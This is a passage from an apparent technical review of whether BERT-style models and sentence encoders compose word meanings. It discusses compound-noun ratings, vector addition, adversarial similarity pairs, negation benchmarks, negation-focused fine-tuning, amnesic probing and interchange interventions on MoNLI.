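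How impressive the distance classifier's score is depends on the mix of labels. If 70 percent of the pairs were non-paraphrases, always answering "no" would score 70 percent. The fine-tuned models tended to answer "no" when the distance was long, which is more persuasive evidence that they relied on it. Fine-tuning on PAWS also left BERT's phrase vectors almost unchanged, so the task apparently didn't require a new way of representing phrases. Still, all five models scored well above the distance classifier, so they must have used something else as well.

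The cue also helps explain the PAWS results in the shuffling experiments. A model can measure how far a word has moved from word positions alone, without knowing what the sentence means. If the Wikipedia version of PAWS used in those experiments contains a similar cue, a model would need word order to score well on it but would not need to combine word meanings.

Fine-tuning on the sentiment of phrases worked slightly better. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases, from single words to whole sentences, so a model trained on it has to learn how an added word changes the sentiment of a phrase. After this training, BERT's best correlation on the reversed phrases rose from about 0.2 to 0.39, with the greatest gain in the fourth-layer vector of the classification marker. RoBERTa got worse. Sentiment is only a small part of meaning, but the result suggests that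 labels on phrases can teach a model something about composition that labels on sentence pairs did not.

### Handguns and muskrats

Compound nouns offer a different comparison, between a whole and its parts. A *handgun* is a kind of gun, and the word *gun* contributes more to its meaning than *hand*. The meaning of *muskrat* is much harder to guess from *musk* and *rat*. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023), in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*, used human ratings of 628 compounds on both questions: which part dominates the meaning (from 0 for the left part to 10 for the right), and how transparent the compound is (from 1 to 7). They predicted both ratings from cosine similarities:

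dominance = 5(R − L) + 5

transparency = 6(L + R)/2 + 1

L is the similarity between the compound and its left part, and R the similarity between the compound and its right part. If *handgun* had a similarity of 0.8 to *gun* and 0.5 to *hand*, its predicted dominance would be 6.5, on the side of *gun*. (People rated it 8.13.)

The larger BERT's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.586 for dominance and 0.476 for transparency. The same formulas gave 0.541 and 0.304 with GloVe's fixed vectors. BERT's advantage depended on averaging each word's vectors over many sentences containing it. When BERT processed each word on its own, it did worse than GloVe on dominance.

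Buijtelaar and Pezzelle then reversed the compounds, so that *wartime* became *timewar*. In the smaller BERT, without sentence context, the correlation between the predictions and the human ratings for the original compounds fell from 0.39 to 0.11. If BERT's vector were only a mixture of *war* and *time*, the order wouldn't matter and the correlation should have stayed the same. They take the drop as a sign that BERT represents how the two parts are related and doesn't rely on shortcuts.

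The drop counts against the simplest mixture, but it has another possible cause. *Wartime* appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data, while *timewar* is an unknown string that BERT has to assemble from pieces. Its vector could differ because of that unfamiliarity, regardless of how BERT represents the relation between time and war. Comparing pairs in which both orders are established words, such as *houseboat* and *boathouse*, would separate the two explanations.

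### Adding word vectors

The oldest recipe for the meaning of a phrase is to add up the vectors of its words, and it still works remarkably well. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, took embeddings from commercial models by Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and from BERT's classification marker. They had a vector u for the first part of a compound, v for the second and w for the whole, and tried six ways of predicting w from u and v. Three of them are

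sum: ŵ = u + v

weighted sum: ŵ = αu + βv

ridge regression: ŵ = Au + Bv + c

where α and β are two numbers, A and B are matrices, c is a constant vector, and a program fits all of these to the data. Ridge regression was the best of the six. These are the average cosine similarities between the predicted and the actual vector for 8,956 compounds such as *bookstore* and *waterfall*:

| Embeddings | Sum | Ridge regression | Separation from unrelated compounds (sum) |
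|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

Cosine similarities aren't comparable across models, so the last column measures how far the similarities between prediction and compound are from those between random pairs of compounds, such as *bookstore* and *seashell*, on a scale from 0 (no different) to 1 (completely separate). BERT's high cosine scores are little evidence of good predictions, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are nearly as similar. In the three commercial models, the plain sum reaches 89 percent of the similarity that ridge regression achieves, and its separation score is almost as high.

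Nagar and colleagues conclude that current embedding models are much more compositional than BERT. Part of the difference may arise because they represented BERT's output with the marker's vector, which is a poor summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. The test is also easy to pass, because any vector that retained some trace of both *book* and *store* would resemble their sum more than *bookstore* resembles *seashell*. The list includes compounds like *dumbbell* and *turtleneck*, whose meanings are not the sum of their parts, so a sum that predicted their vectors well would suggest that the vectors misrepresent those meanings.

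The sum also worked for 10,000 invented compounds such as *zoodough*, so the models don't need to have seen a compound before for the sum to work. In the Mistral model, the average similarity was 0.862 for invented compounds and 0.854 for real ones. But a model can learn from other words and phrases how to combine *zoo* and *dough*, so this result doesn't support Nagar and colleagues' inference that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data. Only a comparison with untrained networks or different training data could rule out such learning.

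### Why a sum is not enough

Formally, addition is composition. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, put the standard definition into a formula, with m for the meaning of an expression s and φ for the function that combines its parts:

m(s) = φ(m(s_left), m(s_right))

Addition is a valid but weak choice of φ because, like averaging, it gives the same result whatever the word order. If the vectors are (1, 0) for *dog*, (0, 1) for *bites* and (2, 1) for *man*, then *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* both add up to (3, 2). No readout can recover from that sum who did the biting. Losing word order hardly matters for *red ball*, which describes something that is both red and a ball, but it does matter for *law school* and for nearly every sentence with a subject and an object.

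Weighting the words helps only a little. If the first word counts for 0.6 and the second for 0.4, *law school* and *school law* get different vectors, but the weights depend on each word's position rather than its role. In *the man was bitten by the dog*, the man comes first but is the one bitten. The weighted sum also predicted the compounds no better than the plain sum. Ridge regression is more flexible because its two matrices can store the first and second words in different dimensions. Its better scores could come from this separation, or just from learning what a typical compound's vector looks like.

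None of this means that the commercial models compute sums. Their vectors for two-word phrases lie close to the sum of the word vectors, but the remaining difference could contain the distinctions that addition loses. We can't tell whether it does from a high similarity to the sum. Another comparison by Nagar and colleagues is a little discouraging. In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for *red ball* was closer to *red* plus *ball* than to the vector for *color of ball is red*, even though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

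### Building phrases step by step

All these tests measure composition by its results, but Murty and colleagues looked for it in the computation itself. In a system that builds a sentence from the bottom up, the vector for *red apples* is computed from those two words alone and only later combined with the rest of the sentence. They therefore computed the vector of every stretch of words twice, once normally and once with attention to all words outside it blocked, and measured the distance between the two. For each sentence, they found the tree, or division into nested phrases, with the smallest total distance. This is the tree that best describes what the encoder does, and they compared it with the sentence's grammatical structure.

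They applied the method to small transformers with encoders of two to six layers. Some learned to turn English sentences into logical formulas, and others learned to carry out instructions for rearranging lists. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like during training, and on two of the three datasets the trees moved closer to the correct grammatical trees. On those two datasets, more tree-like models tended to do better on new combinations of familiar parts.

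When Murty and colleagues instead trained encoders on BERT's task of predicting masked words, the trees never moved closer to the grammar. The datasets were tiny next to BERT's 3.3 billion words, so a larger model might behave differently. But the two training tasks do require different things. To produce the formula for *A cookie was blessed*, a model has to mark the cookie as the thing someone blessed, whereas it can often guess a masked word from its neighbours.

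## Do sentence similarity scores follow meaning or wording?

Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a sentence, but it does well on the tests most often used for bi-encoders, which compare cosine scores with human similarity ratings. *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2024) compared 16 scoring methods on such tests. On a standard benchmark of captions, headlines and forum posts, averaged word vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.69 and Sentence-BERT at 0.84. On a small set of dictionary definitions, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.94.

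A method that can't distinguish *dog bites man* from *man bites dog* therefore achieves most of a modern encoder's score. Fodor and colleagues conclude that the ratings in these datasets mainly reflect how similar the words are. Sentences with similar meanings usually do have similar words, so the raters aren't at fault, but a high correlation can't show whether an encoder's scores follow meaning or wording.

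### Pairs on which wording misleads

To separate meaning from wording, Fodor and colleagues wrote 2,800 new sentence pairs, a dataset called STS3k. Every sentence is a single clause with a subject, a verb and an object, sometimes with details such as a time or a place. About 500 people rated the pairs, and each pair received about 20 ratings. The 1,065 ordinary pairs differ in how much their two sentences have in common. One example is *Malaria infects millions of people each year* and *Malaria occurs mostly in tropical countries*.

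In the 1,735 adversarial pairs, similarity in wording does not match similarity in meaning. In 679 of them, the second sentence repeats the first and adds details. For example, one sentence describes a plane crashing in the desert, and the other describes a cargo plane crashing in the rocky desert at night, near an oasis. The added details leave the event much the same but lower the proportion of shared words. Another 914 pairs swap two, three or four parts of the sentence. *The professor asked the student for help* becomes *The student asked the professor for help*, and a firm that paid for a project with the new government becomes a new government that *projected increased pay for the firm*. The rest are 71 paraphrases with few shared words and 71 pairs that describe opposite situations without using words like *not*.

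These are some of the correlations with the human ratings:

| | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| InferSent | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DefSent | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid with semantic roles | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The averaged vectors score below zero because they rate the swaps as more similar than the pairs with added details, while people do the opposite. The Sentence-BERT in the table is a later version built on MPNet, a relative of BERT, and trained on a large collection of sentence pairs. It does better than averaging but scores only just above zero. People's ratings fall steadily as more parts of a sentence change places, but the cosine scores of Sentence-BERT and the OpenAI model hardly change.

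DefSent, the exception among the encoders, is a RoBERTa model further trained to match about 100,000 words with their dictionary definitions. Fodor and colleagues can't explain why this helps. DefSent does no better than Sentence-BERT on the older benchmarks, so those benchmarks don't show its advantage.

The last row is a simple system that Fodor and colleagues built to show what is missing. It first works out who did what in each sentence, then averages fixed word vectors within each role and compares the sentences role by role:

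similarity = Σ βᵢ · cos(rᵢ, rᵢ′) / Σ βᵢ

Here rᵢ and rᵢ′ are the averages for role i in the two sentences. The weight β is 3 for the verb, 2 for each of the main participants, and 0.5 for details such as time and manner. Suppose the vectors for *professor* and *student* have a cosine similarity of 0.5. When the two swap roles, the verb and the help still match perfectly, so the score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 9 = 0.78. The plain averages of the two sentences would be identical and score 1.

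Fodor and colleagues corrected part of this hybrid's automatic role labelling by hand, but a second hybrid, which relied on an automatic parser throughout, still reached 0.63 on the ordinary pairs and 0.61 on the adversarial ones. Neither would make a good general-purpose encoder. On image captions, for example, the first hybrid's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.57, compared with 0.93 for Sentence-BERT. But both hybrids use the same kind of fixed word vectors as the plain average, so the difference on the adversarial pairs must come from keeping the roles apart.

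### Shared nouns matter most

A regression can show which parts of a sentence a cosine score depends on. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, generated 672 sentences such as *The cat quickly chases the robot*, which gives 225,456 pairs. They then estimated how much each thing that two sentences have in common adds to their cosine similarity, in standard deviations. The table compares an MPNet encoder trained for sentence similarity with averaged vectors from the larger BERT:

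| What the two sentences share | MPNet encoder | Averaged BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | 2.98 | 1.60 |
| The same two nouns, with roles swapped | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.56 |

With the MPNet encoder, a sentence about a cat chasing a robot is almost as similar to one about a robot chasing a cat as it is to another sentence about a cat acting on a robot. Keeping the roles the same raises the similarity score by only 0.13 standard deviations. A shared verb raises it about half as much as a shared subject. The difference is larger in sentences without an object, where a shared verb adds 0.74 and a shared subject adds 2.26.

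These numbers come from a few templates and a short list of words, so some of the advantage for nouns could be due to the particular words, although Nikolaev and Padó got similar results with other words. The size of the bias also depends on the kind of sentence. In longer sentences with three verbs and three objects, shared nouns mattered only slightly more than shared verbs (0.93 against 0.78).

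Training for similarity also helped. Averaged BERT vectors depend heavily on punctuation, articles and long relative clauses, while the trained encoder mostly discounts these and gives more weight to the main participants. Nikolaev and Padó think the training data explain both the improvement and the bias. The MPNet encoder was trained on over a billion pairs, many of them from question-and-answer sites and Reddit threads. Two posts in the same thread usually mention the same people and things, but they may report quite different events. Training an encoder to put such posts close together therefore encourages it to represent what a sentence is about much more than what the sentence says.

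### Negation depends on the training data

If the training data determine which sentences an encoder scores as similar, the same network should give different scores after training on different data. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested this on negation and antonyms. They changed each of 1,000 Reddit sentences in six ways, such as replacing one word with a synonym or an antonym, misspelling it, or negating the main verb. For 60 encoders, they compared the average cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences, adjusted for how similar each encoder rates random sentences.

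Three of the training regimes used MPNet, which makes for a neat comparison:

| | Synonym | Antonym | Main verb negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, trained on questions and answers | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| MPNet, trained on paraphrases and NLI pairs | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| MPNet, trained on pairs of every kind | 0.92 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

In encoders trained on questions and answers, negating a sentence changes its embedding less than replacing a word with a synonym does. Chiang and colleagues explain that a statement and its negation can both be valid answers to the same question, so this training doesn't push them apart. Training on NLI data does, because negating a premise produces a contradiction. The encoders in the third row were also trained on NLI pairs, but these made up 0.24 percent of the total, apparently too few to have this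 effect.

The older benchmarks don't reveal any of this. Two of the encoders had nearly the same average benchmark score (81.07 and 81.12), but the adjusted similarity between negated sentences and their originals was 0.88 for one and 0.73 for the other.

Lower similarity for negated sentences is still fairly weak evidence of understanding. Since *not* often marks a contradiction in NLI data, an encoder could learn to separate any two sentences when only one contains that word. An encoder that followed this rule would fail the test in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022). For example, the encoder must embed *I'm not innocent* closer to the input *I'm guilty* than either *I'm innocent* or *I'm not guilty*. The correct option always adds or removes a *not* and has the least word overlap with the input.

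The test, called SemAntoNeg, has 3,152 such items, and random guessing would get 33 percent right. The most downloaded encoder in a popular software library got 1.9 percent. A score that far below chance means its similarities follow the wording almost without exception. A version of BERT fine-tuned on NLI got 83.3 percent, and a version of the larger RoBERTa, also fine-tuned on NLI, got 93.6 percent. So a bi-encoder can represent a double reversal like *not innocent* well enough for cosine similarity to detect it. The items are short and follow one pattern, though, and Vahtola and colleagues point out that BERT-type encoders trained on NLI aren't necessarily good at recognizing other paraphrases.

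### Foils from an edited meaning graph

Just choosing the synonyms and antonyms for HEROS took its authors 72 hours. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) automated the job and extended it to other changes of meaning. A parser turns a sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom. For *The snake bites the tiger*, the graph has a node for the biting, linked to the snake as the biter and the tiger as the bitten. A rule then edits the graph, and a generator turns the result back into a sentence. Swapping the two animals gives *The tiger bites the snake*.

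The result is a foil, a sentence worded like the original but different in meaning. The other rules negate or delete part of the graph, or replace a word with its antonym or a more general term (*animal* for *snake*). Li and colleagues kept only the foils that a separate NLI model labelled as contradicting the original with more than 90 percent confidence.

Each foil f joins its original s and a genuine paraphrase p, such as *A tiger is being bitten by a serpent*. An encoder is right on such a triplet if the paraphrase scores higher than the foil:

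triplet accuracy = share of triplets with cos(s, p) > cos(s, f)

An encoder gets a triplet wrong if it gives the foil a higher similarity than the paraphrase, such as 0.90 against 0.82. Guessing would be right half the time. Li and colleagues also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen foil pair. The AUROC compares scores across different sentences, so it also penalizes an encoder whose scores are generally higher for some sentences than for others. The two measures gave similar rankings.

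The test's difficulty depends mostly on the paraphrases. One set took them from PAWS, whose paraphrases share about 90 percent of their words by the Jaccard measure. Most encoders were right on over 90 percent of these triplets, but so was a method that averages fixed word vectors. In the other set, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and the overlap was only about 40 percent. The averaged vectors were right on 33 percent of that set, the best of the 29 encoders (sentence-t5-large) on 82 percent, and the mean was 58 percent.

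Two people checked 200 of the foils and agreed that nearly all of them changed the meaning, but they also found many less fluent than the originals. The process sometimes garbles names, so that David Willetts becomes *David Blankts*. An encoder could give such a foil a low score because of the odd name rather than the changed meaning, so the reported accuracies may be a little too high.

### Is negation the hardest edit or the easiest?

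Li and colleagues conclude that the encoders handle negation poorly, because negation and antonyms account for most of the errors. Their table gives 31 percent for antonyms, 29 for negation, 21 for role swaps, 10 for deletions and 9 for more general terms. These look like error rates, but they add up to 100, so they must be each edit's share of all the errors. Negation and antonyms also supply most of the foils. Dividing the one share by the other changes the order:

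| Edit | Share of errors (%) | Share of foils in the harder set (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 29.2 | 36.5 | 0.80 |
| Antonym | 31.0 | 30.4 | 1.02 |
| More general term | 8.7 | 8.2 | 1.06 |
| Deletion | 10.3 | 9.6 | 1.08 |
| Role swap | 20.8 | 15.3 | 1.36 |

A ratio of 1 means that an edit's share of the errors equals its share of the foils. Negation is below 1, and role swaps are well above it. If all the errors come from the harder set, where the average error rate is 42 percent, encoders are wrong on about 33 percent of the negated foils and 57 percent of the role-swapped ones.

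That largely resolves an apparent conflict with newer results. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of graph edits to test encoders in more than 275 languages, and negation was the easiest edit on average. On a set of 200 languages, the mean accuracy of 17 encoders was 84 percent for negation and 79 or 80 percent for each of the other three edits (role swaps, antonyms and more general terms). But LaBSE, which was trained to match sentences with their translations, did slightly worse on negation than on role swaps.

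The two studies still differ on role swaps, which stand out as the hardest edit in Sentence Smith but not in ALEE. This is probably because ALEE compares an English sentence and its foil with a translation of the original, for example into the Swiss language Romansh. In Sentence Smith, a role-swapped foil has an advantage over a freely worded paraphrase because it shares nearly all its words with the original. It shares hardly any with a Romansh translation, so it loses that advantage in ALEE. LaBSE's results fit this explanation. It scored 55 percent of the harder Sentence Smith triplets correctly and 90 percent of ALEE's triplets in 200 languages, although its training on translations must have helped too.

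The two filters also let through different foils. ALEE rejects a foil only if it comes too close to entailing the original or being entailed by it, so many foils that are just vaguer remain. Sentence Smith keeps only contradictions. Replacing *snake* with *animal* usually produces a sentence that is still true, so few such foils pass Sentence Smith's filter, and those that do probably change the meaning more. That could make this edit look easier in Sentence Smith than it is. The studies also tested mostly different encoders, and ALEE includes many languages with little text online, for which all the scores are lower.

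Length affects accuracy in both kinds of text that ALEE covers. Accuracy was about 15 percent lower when one sentence in a paragraph differed than for sentences on their own. This matters for search systems, which often store one embedding for a whole paragraph.

### Similar is not the same as equivalent

Defenders of the encoders can reply that these tests hold similarity scores to the wrong standard, because a negated sentence can be a good search result even though it is a bad paraphrase. Someone who searches for *vaccines cause autism*, for example, may well want the page that explains why they don't. Chiang and colleagues make the same point about HEROS, which is why they don't provide correct similarity scores for its pairs.

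The ratings in STS3k support this view to some extent. Fodor and colleagues told the raters to consider the similarity of the individual words as well as the overall idea. The raters still gave about 0.4 to pairs in which four parts had changed places. They marked down a sentence and its passive version by about 0.1, although the two are true in exactly the same situations. So human similarity ratings don't measure meaning alone either, and an encoder that gives a swapped pair a fairly high score isn't necessarily wrong.

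But uniformly high scores don't explain the low correlations on the adversarial pairs, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the pairs. People rate the pairs with added details as more similar than the swaps, and the encoders often reverse that order. Triplet accuracy also depends only on order. An encoder that ranks *The tiger bites the snake* above a real paraphrase of *The snake bites the tiger* may be suitable for finding texts about snakes and tigers, but not for checking whether two reports agree.

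Some encoders let the user specify the kind of similarity to measure. In ALEE, one version of the multilingual encoder E5 was instructed to represent every detail of the text. It was right on 90.5 percent of the triplets in 200 languages, compared with 89.0 percent for the ordinary version of the same size. This gain is small, and it may not come from the instruction, because the two versions were also trained differently.

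### What cosine can miss

Cosine similarity could also be at fault, if the vectors record who did what but their cosine doesn't reflect it. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* offers the most direct evidence that cosine can mislead. It represents each sentence in several ways, including the average of its word vectors and the vector of the classification token. In Electra, a model related to BERT, those two vectors are almost at right angles, which should mean that they have little in common. Yet linear probes did about equally well with either on 216 linguistic tasks, and a decoder trained to recognize sentence structure from one could be applied to the other. In RoBERTa, by contrast, vectors that were close together gave quite different results on the tasks.

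This is a good argument against reading much into the cosine between two vectors from an untuned model. It applies less clearly to Sentence-BERT and its successors, which are trained so that cosine, or something close to it, is useful. The study tested none of those models. It also compares different vectors for one sentence, whereas a similarity score compares the same kind of vector for two sentences.

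Fodor and colleagues tested these encoders by freezing their embeddings, reducing each to eight numbers, and training small networks to predict the human ratings from both sentences' numbers. When trained on a random selection of STS3k pairs, the larger of these networks reached correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 with the ratings of the remaining pairs. These results seem to show that the embeddings contained information that cosine similarity did not capture.

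However, Fodor and colleagues report that all the models reached this level, including averaged word vectors. An average can't record who asked whom for help. But two sentences with the same words have identical averages, and a network can learn from examples that identical averages mean a swapped pair, which people rate lower. Pairs with added details are also easy to recognize because one sentence is longer than the other. The networks may have learned to tell the types of pair apart and give each type its usual rating.

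Training on the ordinary pairs alone removes that opportunity, since they contain no systematic swaps. After such training, none of the networks built on transformer embeddings could predict the ratings of the adversarial pairs. This result covers only one type of readout, with eight numbers per sentence, though Fodor and colleagues got similar results without the reduction. Cosine probably does hide some information about roles, but it is still unknown whether a better readout could find it without training on swaps.

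### Training on negated sentences

Where an encoder's training data give it no reason to separate a sentence from its negation, an obvious remedy is to add data that do. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite 31,000 sentences in six ways each. Four of the versions negate the sentence, for example with *not*, with *no*, with a prefix like *un-*, or by changing the main verb to its opposite. The other two hedge it, with words like *probably* or *reportedly*. The training then draws the hedged version closer to the original and pushes the negated one away. For an original q, a hedged version h and a single negated version n, the loss is

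−log [ e^cos(q, h) / (e^cos(q, h) + e^cos(q, n)) ]

If both versions have a similarity of 0.8 to the original, the loss is 0.69. The loss drops to 0.47 if the negated version's similarity falls to 0.3.

The starting point was the MPNet encoder trained on over a billion pairs. For *Global warming is real*, the original encoder gave *Global warming is a hoax* a similarity of 0.81, slightly more than the 0.78 it gave to a sentence saying that there is no doubt about it. After the extra training, the scores were 0.39 and 0.85. Truong and colleagues call the new encoder HedgeMPNet and compare it with NegMPNet, an earlier attempt that trained the same encoder on other negation data:

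| Test | Chance | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR: ranking two documents for two contrasting queries | 25 | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: searches that exclude something | 50 | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: similarity ratings of negated sentences | 0 | 34.9 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| M3: negated and hedged biomedical statements | 0 | 16.2 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| General benchmark, average of 56 datasets | – | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

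NegMPNet shows that gains on one test may not carry over to another. It has the best score on Cannot, but its training included data from the same source. On ExcluIR, where a typical query is for an actor's films other than a given one, its score fell from 69 percent to slightly below chance.

HedgeMPNet improved on all four tests. The gain on M3 is the least impressive, because that test gives hedged statements the highest target score and negated ones the lowest, as the training data does. The gain on NevIR is more impressive. NevIR counts an item as correct only if the encoder ranks both documents correctly for both queries, so an encoder that puts the same document first both times scores zero on that item. This is how the original MPNet could score well below chance. HedgeMPNet scores 40.6 percent, so it still fails on most items.

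The improvement also came with lower scores on general tasks. The average fell by less than two points, but the score for retrieval, the main use of such encoders, fell from 43 to 36. Adding more negation data increased both the gains on the negation tests and the losses elsewhere.

Truong and colleagues didn't test whether their training makes an encoder more sensitive to other changes of meaning, such as role swaps. Results on STS3k give some reason to doubt that sensitivity spreads easily. Fodor and colleagues fine-tuned all of Sentence-BERT's weights on the dataset and compared two ways of dividing it:

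| | No training on STS3k | Trained on a random selection | Trained on ordinary pairs, tested on adversarial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.17 | 0.8–0.85 | 0.4 |
| Hybrid with semantic roles | 0.65 | 0.8–0.85 | 0.57 |

Sentence-BERT learned to predict ratings for the kinds of pairs it was trained on, but only part of that ability carried over to the adversarial pairs. The training data is partly responsible. Averaged word vectors do well on the ordinary pairs, so training on those pairs hardly penalizes an encoder that relies on wording. The rise from 0.17 to 0.4 may even be more than one should expect from such data.

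Giving an encoder explicit information about roles hasn't solved the problem either. S3BERT is a version of Sentence-BERT trained partly with meaning graphs of the kind that Sentence Smith edits. On the adversarial pairs, its correlation with human ratings was 0.12, about the same as without the graphs.

Larger models help to a degree. In ALEE, the smallest of three Qwen3 embedding models (0.6 billion parameters) averaged 69 percent across the three collections, and the largest (8 billion) averaged 80 percent. LaBSE, less than a tenth the size of the largest Qwen3 model, averaged 88 percent. The distinctions an encoder has learned to make seem to matter more here than its size.

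The most encouraging results come from sentence-t5-large, which was trained on question-and-answer pairs and NLI data. It had the highest overall score in Sentence Smith, did well on every type of edit, including role swaps, and scored 78 percent on SemAntoNeg. Its training wasn't designed for any of these tests, so its sensitivity to meaning carries over to them to some extent. But it ranked only 16th among the same 29 models on MTEB, the general benchmark that many developers use to choose an encoder.

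## Do models use the meaning they encode?

A model's vectors can contain a distinction that has no effect on its answers. For example, the BERT model that fails on HANS confuses sentence pairs that a new classifier trained on its vectors can separate.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers erase that information from the hidden state or replace it with the corresponding information from another sentence. They then run the remaining layers as usual and check whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model did not depend on the information at that point. If it changes, the information may have mattered, or the intervention may have damaged something else.

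### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from the smaller BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. They began with an ordinary linear probe, for parts of speech, say. The probe's weights identify directions in the vector space that reveal the property. For a single direction w of length 1, this projection removes it from a hidden vector h:

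h′ = h − (w · h) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h = 2.6 and h′ = (1.44, −1.08). Since w · h′ = 0, this probe can no longer extract any information from the vector. Another probe might still succeed using other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the projected vectors, projected again, and repeated this until a new probe scored at most one point higher than always guessing the most common label would.

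Removing any large number of directions could hurt BERT's predictions, so the control removes the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and BERT got 94 percent of them right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
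|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes can find phrase boundaries in these vectors, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt the model's performance, so a good probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance, though six properties are too few to settle how the two relate in general.

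The low score in the row for grammatical relations is less informative than it seems. The removal leaves only 30 dimensions, and removing random directions instead lowers accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, accuracy fell to 4.7 percent whether they removed the directions that encode grammatical relations or random ones.

The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is more convincing. With the words masked, removing the tag information cut BERT's accuracy from 57 to 33 percent, while removing random directions cut it only to 55 percent. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as *the*, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. That makes sense, because there are few determiners to choose from and thousands of nouns.

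Erasing a property can also remove other information that correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct tags as extra input and retrained its output step. With the words visible, accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Erasure may also remove too little, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, later layers largely recovered them when the words were visible. Phrase boundaries did matter somewhat in the middle layers when the words were masked, so BERT may have finished using them by the last layer. An unchanged answer after erasure is therefore evidence only about the layer tested and the form of the information erased.

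### One word changed, with and without *not*

Erasure can show that a model relies on a property, but not how the model uses it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, tested whether BERT combines two pieces of meaning correctly. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 inference pairs in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one noun. They made the pairs by using WordNet to replace a noun in an SNLI sentence with a more general or more specific one.

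*The three children are holding flowers* entails that they are holding plants, but holding plants doesn't entail holding flowers. Adding *not* reverses the direction, so *The three children are not holding plants* entails that they are not holding flowers. The MoNLI dataset contains 1,202 such pairs with *not* and 1,476 without. Every pair appears in both orders, once labelled "entailment" and once "neutral", so word overlap can't predict the label.

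A short algorithm solves the whole dataset:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, which runs either from specific to general or from general to specific.
2. If the sentences contain *not*, reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result runs from specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

After training on SNLI, BERT correctly classified 94.4 percent of the pairs without *not* but only 2.2 percent of the pairs with it. It evidently handled the first step and skipped the second. SNLI contains only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, but adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000, to the training data barely changed the result.

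Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on some of the *not* pairs and tested it on *not* pairs with other nouns. BERT scored 90 percent, and its SNLI score barely changed. They consider this weak evidence that BERT follows the algorithm, but it may be even weaker than they suggest. A model that ignores word order scored 95.5 percent on the same test, though its SNLI score fell by 13 points. Every test item contains *not*, so a model can score well by learning the reversed labels directly, without a separate reversal step.

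### Swapping one hidden vector

If BERT follows the algorithm, some hidden vector should store the relation between the nouns before BERT accounts for *not*. An interchange intervention tests this by copying a vector from one example, the source, into the same place in another, the base. The remaining layers then process the base example using the copied vector.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with *trees* and *elms* as the base and *pugs* and *dogs* as the source. The sentences here are made up around those words:

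| | Relation between the nouns | Contains *not* | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: *The garden does not have trees.* → *The garden does not have elms.* | general to specific | yes | entailment |
| Source: *The family has pugs.* → *The family has dogs.* | specific to general | no | entailment |
| Base with the source's relation | specific to general | yes | neutral |

If the vector for the hypothesis's noun stores the relation, replacing the vector for *elms* with the one for *dogs* should change BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral". Both original answers are "entailment", so swapping vectors that stored only the final answer would not change it.

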